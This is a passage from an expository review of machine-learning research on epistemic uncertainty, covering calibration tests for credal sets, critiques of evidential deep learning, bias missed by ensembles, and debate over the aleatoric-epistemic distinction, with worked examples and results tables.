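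The calibrated average can also classify less accurately than the equally weighted one. On the same photographs, a deep ensemble with equal weights had an accuracy of 83.3% and a calibration error of 0.168. The weights found by the search reduced the calibration error to 0.015, but accuracy fell to 76.4%, below the 78.0% of a single network.

### Weights that depend on the input

A rejection in the 2023 test does not prove that the credal sets miss the truth, because the weights must be the same everywhere. Suppose the inputs fall into two regions:

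| | First member | Second member | Truth | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Region B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The set contains the true probability in both regions, at its edge. With a fixed weight w on the first member, the average is 0.8 − 0.2w in region A, which is right only if w = 1, and 0.5 − 0.2w in region B, which is right only if w = 0. No fixed average is calibrated, because the average always differs between the two regions and an error in one therefore cannot cancel an error in the other. If the weight can vary by region, the average is right in both with w = 1 in region A and w = 0 in region B.

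Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, allow exactly this. They train a neural network that takes an input and returns the weights for it. The network minimises

average score + 0.01 × calibration error

The score is a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0). In region A, the average penalty is 0.24 for predicting 0.6 and 0.28 for predicting 0.8. In region B, it is 0.25 for predicting 0.5 and 0.29 for predicting 0.3. The network therefore learns to use the first member in A and the second in B. Minimising the calibration error alone would be less reliable, since a set can contain many calibrated predictions, some as uninformative as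 the base rate.

The calibration error is also new. The researchers estimate the outcome frequencies for each prediction from all the examples rather than from bins, using a function called a kernel to give more weight to examples with similar predictions. The resulting error measures calibration in distribution, and it changes smoothly, so a network can be trained on it. The two main versions are CE₂, based on the squared distance between predicted and estimated probabilities, and CE_KL, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference related to the log loss that most classifiers minimise in training.

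The weights come from one dataset and the test uses another. The test draws 100 sets of artificial labels from the learned combination, computes the error for each, and compares the real error with the results. The 2023 test used the same data to find the weights with the smallest error and to decide whether to reject, so that error could be small partly by luck, which made rejections too rare.

### False alarms and missed failures

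Jürgens and colleagues compared the two tests on simulated data, with 200 runs per setting, using 400 examples to learn the weights and another 400 for testing. They plot the error rates without tabulating them. The new test's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level, which at 5% would mean about 10 false alarms in 200 runs. It was slightly higher in some settings because weights learned on one sample are not quite the best for another. The 2023 test's rate was far below the chosen level. A third method, which tests only the plain average of the members, raised far too many false alarms because that average may be miscalibrated even when another weighted average is calibrated.

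With two classes and two models, the new test missed almost no failures, even when the truth lay at most 0.02 outside the set. With five classes and ten models, it also had more power than the 2023 test, except with one of the four kernel-based errors, which was unreliable in general.

The paper also offers a proof that the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as both datasets grow. The proof relies on the best-scoring combination being calibrated, which is guaranteed if the set contains the true probabilities but can fail otherwise. In the earlier example, the patients have risks of 90% and 10%, and the two models always predict 0.4 and 0.6. The calibrated prediction of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. Predicting 0.6 for high-risk patients and 0.4 for the others scores 0.18, and the calibration penalty adds less than 0.01, so the network should learn this combination. It isn't calibrated,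 and with enough data the test would reject it. This is a false alarm under the stated null hypothesis, but rejecting the set is still right because it contains no patient's true risk. The simulations do not cover such cases, because the set contains the true probabilities whenever the null hypothesis holds in them.

### Results on photographs

The researchers then tested deep ensembles and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used two network designs, so each cell of the table shows the number of rejections out of two.

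| Model | CIFAR-10, CE_KL | CIFAR-10, CE₂ | CIFAR-100, CE_KL | CIFAR-100, CE₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dropout, 20% of units off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dropout, 50% of units off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The test rejected calibration in 11 of 24 cases, 3 of 12 with CE_KL and 8 of 12 with CE₂. For one deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, the p-value was 1.00 with CE_KL and 0.00 with CE₂. In theory both errors are zero exactly when the model is calibrated, so at least one of these estimates must be misleading. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the test rejects less often with CE_KL because the networks were trained with the log loss. Another likely reason is that 5,000 test examples are few for estimating frequencies over 100 classes. The simulations had at most five classes, so they do not show which result to trust.

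Testing the plain average led to the same decision as using the learned weights in all 24 cases, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Input-dependent weights matter in the two-region example and in the simulations, but the results on these photographs provide no evidence that they matter for ordinary ensembles.

### What a pass or a rejection means

The test can pass an invalid set if it has too little data or uses the wrong error measure. It can also reject a valid set, because it only checks the combination that the network learned, and a better network might have found a calibrated one. Learning the weights also takes labelled data that could have been used to train the ensemble, which amounted to 5,000 images in the CIFAR experiments.

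Wide sets pass easily because neither test penalises width. A set that contains every possible distribution always contains the true one, but it is useless. Mortier and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why more dropout led to fewer rejections for confidence calibration, since dropout makes the predictions more varied and the set larger. In other work, Jürgens addressed the separate question of whether a set is as wide as it should be, using the reference distribution, which is the spread of predictions after retraining on fresh datasets.

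Having several human labels per example allows a more direct check of validity, because the share of votes for each label approximates its true probability. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) did this for several kinds of credal set in *probly*, a software package from Hüllermeier's group. Sets spanned by an ensemble's predictions contained the label distribution for 3% of inputs on the MiceBone dataset, 27% on QualityMRI and 23% on a synthetic dataset. These sets were narrow, with an average range of about 0.12 or 0.13 per class. Another method reached 83% on QualityMRI, but its average range was 0.67. Some of the misses may be due to errors in the vote shares, which are only estimates, but such errors are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 3%.

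Jürgens and colleagues list further limits of their test. It gives one result for all inputs together, so it does not show which inputs a set fails on. It offers no way to enlarge a set that fails, and it covers classification but not regression.

### Sets and distributions in practice

The same ensemble can also yield a second-order distribution, which gives each member's prediction equal weight. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built both the set and the distribution from the same predictions, so any difference in performance comes from the representation or the uncertainty measure. They used six kinds of model, with ten training runs each, and three uncertainty measures per representation.

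One task was selective prediction, in which the model declines the most uncertain cases and the score reflects accuracy on the rest. The other was detecting images unlike the training data by their high epistemic uncertainty. The detection score is an AUC, as in Stock's tests, and here it measures how well uncertainty ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones. The table shows averages for models trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

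| Representation | Uncertainty measure | Selective prediction | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 |
| Distribution | Label-wise variance | 0.982 | 0.769 |
| Distribution | Wasserstein distance | 0.982 | 0.817 |
| Set | Generalised Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 |
| Set | Entropy difference | 0.976 | 0.780 |
| Set | Maximum mean imprecision | 0.982 | 0.804 |

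Neither representation was consistently better. In detection, the best set-based measure beat the best distribution-based one by 0.013, while the choice of measure within either representation made a difference of about 0.05. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's introduction describes two measures for splitting a credal set's uncertainty, generalised Hartley and the entropy difference. Generalised Hartley ranked first among the set-based measures, and the entropy difference ranked last. However, generalised Hartley requires a calculation over every subset of the labels, which means 1,024 subsets for ten labels and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

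Hofman and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where the best methods for both tasks included sets as well as distributions.

These scores do not measure whether the sets are valid, because both tasks depend only on how the inputs rank by uncertainty. In a two-class problem, halving the width of every set would leave the ranking by width unchanged, even though fewer sets would contain the truth. Wang and colleagues also build their sets from the lowest and highest probability for each class, which makes the sets at least as wide as those that Mortier and Jürgens test. On Hofman and colleagues' synthetic dataset, this wider construction raised the share of sets containing the label distribution from 23% to 31%.

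## Mira Jürgens and Sebastián Jiménez: whether methods measure epistemic uncertainty

The calibration tests do not penalise width, so they do not determine how much epistemic uncertainty a method should report for a given input. Mira Jürgens and later Sebastián Jiménez studied this question by comparing the uncertainty that various methods report with how much predictions vary when a model is retrained.

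### Evidential deep learning

Training an ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as training one. *Evidential deep learning* needs less because a single network outputs a second-order distribution directly. With two classes, the network typically returns two positive numbers, α and β, for each input. They define a Beta distribution over the probability of the first class. Its average is α/(α + β), and it gets narrower as α + β grows. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100) both have an average of 0.5, but the first is flat from 0 to 1, while the second puts about 95% of its weight between 0.43 and 0.57.

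The training data contain only outcomes, so no single example shows how wide the distribution should be. The width therefore depends heavily on the loss, the penalty that training minimises.

In two papers, Viktor Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman found these losses unsound. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), they argued that epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows and reach zero with unlimited data. They showed that a common type of classification loss can be lowest for a distribution with no epistemic uncertainty, even when data are limited. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), they extended the idea of a proper scoring rule to second-order distributions and showed that the existing losses are not proper in this sense.

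### The reference distribution

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended this criticism to regression and to counts, and proposed a yardstick. Draw a new training set of N examples, train an ordinary first-order model on it and record its prediction for an input x. Repeating this many times gives the *reference distribution*:

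q_N(θ | x) = P(θ̂_D(x) = θ)

Here D is a random training set of size N, and θ̂_D(x) is the prediction of the model trained on it. If most retrained models predict a risk between 0.55 and 0.75 for a patient, a faithful second-order distribution for that patient should be about as wide as that range.

The reference distribution depends on the network, the loss and the training algorithm as well as on the data, so Jürgens and her co-authors do not treat it as the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty. They argue that an evidential method should come close to it when the method's network and training are comparable.

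They reviewed 16 published methods, which use two types of loss. Six methods average over the second-order distribution and compute the loss of the average prediction. The other ten compute the loss for every first-order prediction and then average the losses. The table shows both types of loss for three second-order distributions with an average of 0.5. Both use the log loss, −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the outcome that occurred. By symmetry, the result is the same for either outcome.

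| Second-order distribution | Loss of the average prediction | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Beta(100, 100), narrow | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Spike at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the loss is computed on the average prediction, all three distributions score the same, so the network can return any of them, depending on chance factors in training such as the random starting point. The same problem occurs in regression. For counts, the solution is unique, but the distribution that best fits the scatter of the counts need not match the reference distribution.

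Averaging the losses always favours narrower distributions. Suppose a distribution gives equal weight to probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The losses are 2.30 and 0.11, which average 1.20, worse than the 0.69 for predicting 0.5. Training therefore pushes the network towards a spike. Jürgens and colleagues prove that a spike minimises this type of loss regardless of the size of the training set, provided the network is flexible enough and the first-order loss is convex, as the log loss is.

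Most methods add a regulariser, a penalty of strength λ that keeps the second-order distribution close to a fixed one, usually the flat distribution. The researchers show that this amounts to an "uncertainty budget", in which λ fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples and the loss only affects how the network divides it among them. In the coin-like example above, adding such a regulariser to the loss of the average prediction would select Beta(1, 1), whether the network was trained on a hundred examples or a million.

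The theorem behind this argument is fairly weak. It proves only that, for any source of data, the result differs from the reference distribution for some λ and some input. This does not rule out that a well-chosen λ would work, and the evidence on whether one would comes from simulation.

### What the simulations found

The main simulation had two classes and one feature, x. The true probability of the first class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and the training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, so this probability ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. Jürgens and her co-authors estimated the reference distribution by training a small network on each of 100 resampled datasets. They did this for datasets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

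Without a regulariser, averaging the losses gave almost no epistemic uncertainty at any sample size. Adding one widened the distributions, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for x outside the training range. The researchers tried six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, and the distance from the reference stayed relatively large for all of them.

They also trained each method 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights. When they averaged the losses, α and β were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as the theory predicts for a distribution shrinking towards a spike. When they used the loss of the average prediction, α and β varied widely between runs. Regularisation largely fixed both problems by stabilising the training, but this does not make the width of the resulting distribution correct.

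In a similar regression experiment, the average predictions were close to those of the reference models but the epistemic uncertainty was not, so a user who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. The experiments used small networks on problems with one feature, and the errors may differ in size in larger systems. The theorems about the losses do not depend on the number of features.

Evidential methods often do well at detecting inputs unlike the training data. Jürgens and her co-authors accept this, because detection depends only on how the uncertainty scores rank the inputs. They hypothesize that the scores may actually measure how common similar inputs were in training.

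Shen, Ryu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024). They found that these methods can give nonzero estimates of epistemic uncertainty even with unlimited data, and are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They proposed having the network also learn the variation between trained models, which improves the estimates but takes more computation.

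### Bias that looks like noise

The reference distribution shows how much predictions vary after retraining, but all the retrained models may be wrong in the same direction. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) discuss this problem in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, which they posted in May 2025 and revised into a position paper for ICML 2026.

They start from a standard result in statistics. Let f be the true average outcome for an input, σ² the variance of the noise around it, and f̂ a model's prediction. Over new outcomes and retrained models,

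expected squared error = σ² + (f − average f̂)² + variance of f̂

The expected squared error is the sum of the noise variance, the squared bias and the variance of the predictions. Suppose patients of a certain type stay in hospital for 10 days on average, with a noise variance of 4, and retrained models predict 7 days on average, with a variance of 1. The expected squared error is then 4 + 9 + 1 = 14. Only the noise is aleatoric, so the epistemic part is 9 + 1 = 10, but a method that measures only the spread of predictions would estimate it as at most 1.

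The missing 9 does not simply disappear. Many regression networks output a variance σ̂² along with each prediction, and researchers read it as the aleatoric uncertainty. Training minimises

(y − f̂)² / (2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂²

For a given prediction, this is lowest on average when σ̂² equals the expected squared error of that prediction. Jiménez and colleagues therefore write, following an earlier derivation by Zhang and colleagues (2024),

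E[σ̂²] = (f − f̂)² + σ²

A network that predicts 7 days learns a noise variance of about 13 instead of 4. This variance includes most of the network's own error as if it were randomness in the patients, so more data or a better model would seem pointless. However, the formula describes errors on new outcomes, and a network that has memorised its training data can instead learn a variance that is too small.

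Bias has two sources. *Approximation error*, which the 2021 introduction calls model uncertainty, arises when, for example, a straight line has to fit a curve. *Estimation bias* arises when training systematically misses the best rule in the family, because data are limited and techniques such as stopping training early favour simple rules.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman had largely disregarded model uncertainty for very flexible networks. Jiménez and his co-authors agree that the approximation error vanishes for such networks, but argue that the estimation bias remains. Regularisation tends to hide this bias, since it makes predictions vary less while increasing the bias. The estimated epistemic uncertainty of a heavily regularised network can therefore be low even when its predictions are consistently wrong.

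### What an ensemble leaves out

Methods that measure variance can also miss part of it. Suppose researchers draw two datasets and train two networks on each, with different random starting weights. The first pair predicts 6 and 8 days, and the second pair predicts 10 and 12. The total variance of the four predictions is 5. The variance within each pair is 1, which is the *procedural* part, caused by randomness in training. The pairs average 7 and 11, and the variance of these averages is 4, which is the *data* part, caused by the choice of training set.

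A deep ensemble trains all its members on the same dataset, so in this example it would measure a variance of 1 and miss the other 4, however many members it had. A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random sample of the original dataset, which should capture some of the data part, but the sample can contain only examples from that dataset.

Jiménez and his co-authors tested eight methods on artificial data with one feature. The true curve was hard to learn on the left, where the data had almost no noise, and simple on the right, where the data were noisy. To build the reference distribution, they drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The table shows the average epistemic variance that each method gave for two sizes of training set.

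| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference distribution** | **0.041** | **0.013** |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Dropout network | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

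With 100 examples, the deep ensemble reported about a sixth of the reference variance. When the researchers removed the part due to the data from the reference, the two were much closer, which supports their explanation. The ensemble also reported substantial noise on the left, where there was almost none, and little epistemic uncertainty there, although its predictions were clearly wrong. Its average bias was 0.147. Squaring this to compare it with a variance gives about 0.022, three times the epistemic variance it reported.

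According to the paper's text, the estimates of all the methods fall below the reference, but in the table the last three methods, all Bayesian approximations, are above it with 100 examples, and two of them still are with 500. Jiménez and his co-authors attribute high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the data, which is plausible, but overestimating uncertainty is a different error from underestimating it. The reference also comes from ordinary neural networks, so it is a natural comparison for a deep ensemble but not for a Gaussian process.

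### Taxi journeys

Fresh datasets are rarely available outside simulations. To approximate them, the researchers divided 1.2 million New York taxi journeys into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of the journey time. The average variance of the resulting 500 predictions was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave an estimate of 0.0083, again closer to the procedural part than to the total. The gap was much smaller than in the simulation.

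The taxi data offer less support for the argument about bias. The deep ensemble's average noise estimate was 0.1222, almost the same as the benchmark of 0.1218, although the estimates were further off where the model's bias was high. The true noise is unknown, so the benchmark came from networks trained on all the journeys. If those networks share a bias with the ensemble, this comparison cannot reveal it.

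### Advice for high-stakes use

Jiménez and his co-authors make three recommendations for systems where safety matters:

1. **Check for bias separately**, using held-out data or expert knowledge.
2. **Treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds** on the uncertainty that one could reduce.
3. **Use several methods**, since they capture different parts of the uncertainty.

Held-out data help with the first recommendation because averaging errors over a group of similar cases cancels much of the noise but leaves any bias the group shares. Averaging does not reveal biases that cancel out within the group. The second recommendation suits deep ensembles but is unsafe as a general rule. In the simulation with 100 examples, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation gave variances about 50 and 100 times the reference, respectively, and the bias was far too small to account for the excess.

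The researchers also want new methods to be compared with a reference distribution, in addition to the usual tests such as detecting unfamiliar inputs. This comparison can take a lot of computation and data. The simulation used 200 networks for each sample size, and the taxi study needed over a million examples.

### Whether the distinction holds at all

Whether all bias counts as epistemic depends on how one defines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, list seven schools of thought on the two and argue that several contradict each other. For example, when a straight line is fitted to curved data, some error remains even with unlimited data. One school calls this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, and another calls it epistemic because a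 curve could. Under the first definition, it is correct for a network to report its approximation error as noise. Estimation bias is harder to call aleatoric, because the model family already contains a better rule.

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. In their critique, Wimmer and colleagues describe a learner that treats the outcome as already fixed but does not know which outcome it is. Mutual information is at its maximum for this learner, but a measure based on the number of plausible models would be close to zero, because the learner has only two candidate probabilities, 0 and 1.

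Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of many methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This is strong evidence that existing methods fail to separate the two, but weaker evidence against the distinction itself, since poor estimates of two different things can be correlated. Kirchhof and his co-authors reply that even in a simple linear model the two parts do not add up to the total uncertainty. That counts against additive formulas, including the entropy split, but the two parts could still be distinct.

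Kirchhof and his co-authors are mainly concerned with chatbots. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. The uncertainty is irreducible given the question as asked, but the chatbot can remove it by asking which country the user means. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already said that the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty makes sense only for a fixed set of features. Kirchhof and his co-authors answer that a chatbot's possible inputs, all strings of text up to some length, stay the same throughout the conversation. They recommend research on how chatbots can ask useful follow-up questions and explain uncertainty in words.

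Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They argue that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers want to measure, and propose defining uncertainty by the decisions it should support.

Yusuf Sale, Nikita Kotelevskii, Maxim Panov and Hüllermeier take the opposite side in *The aleatoric-epistemic dichotomy of uncertainty is meaningful and indispensable for machine learning* (2026). *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026), which Sale and Hüllermeier co-wrote, gives a practical reason for keeping the distinction, which is that only epistemic uncertainty is reducible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this premise, as its title indicates.

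González-García and colleagues keep both concepts without requiring them to add up. They define the epistemic uncertainty of a credal set as half the largest distance between two of its members, and the aleatoric uncertainty as a range of values, one for each member. For a set of disease probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.4, the aleatoric uncertainty ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and the total is 0.9. This avoids one objection to additive formulas, but the result still depends on the set, which a single badly calibrated ensemble member can distort.

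The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Kirchhof and his co-authors accept that the two terms are still useful when training a model, particularly for choosing which examples to label next. They ask anyone who uses the terms to state which definition they mean and what the estimate is for.
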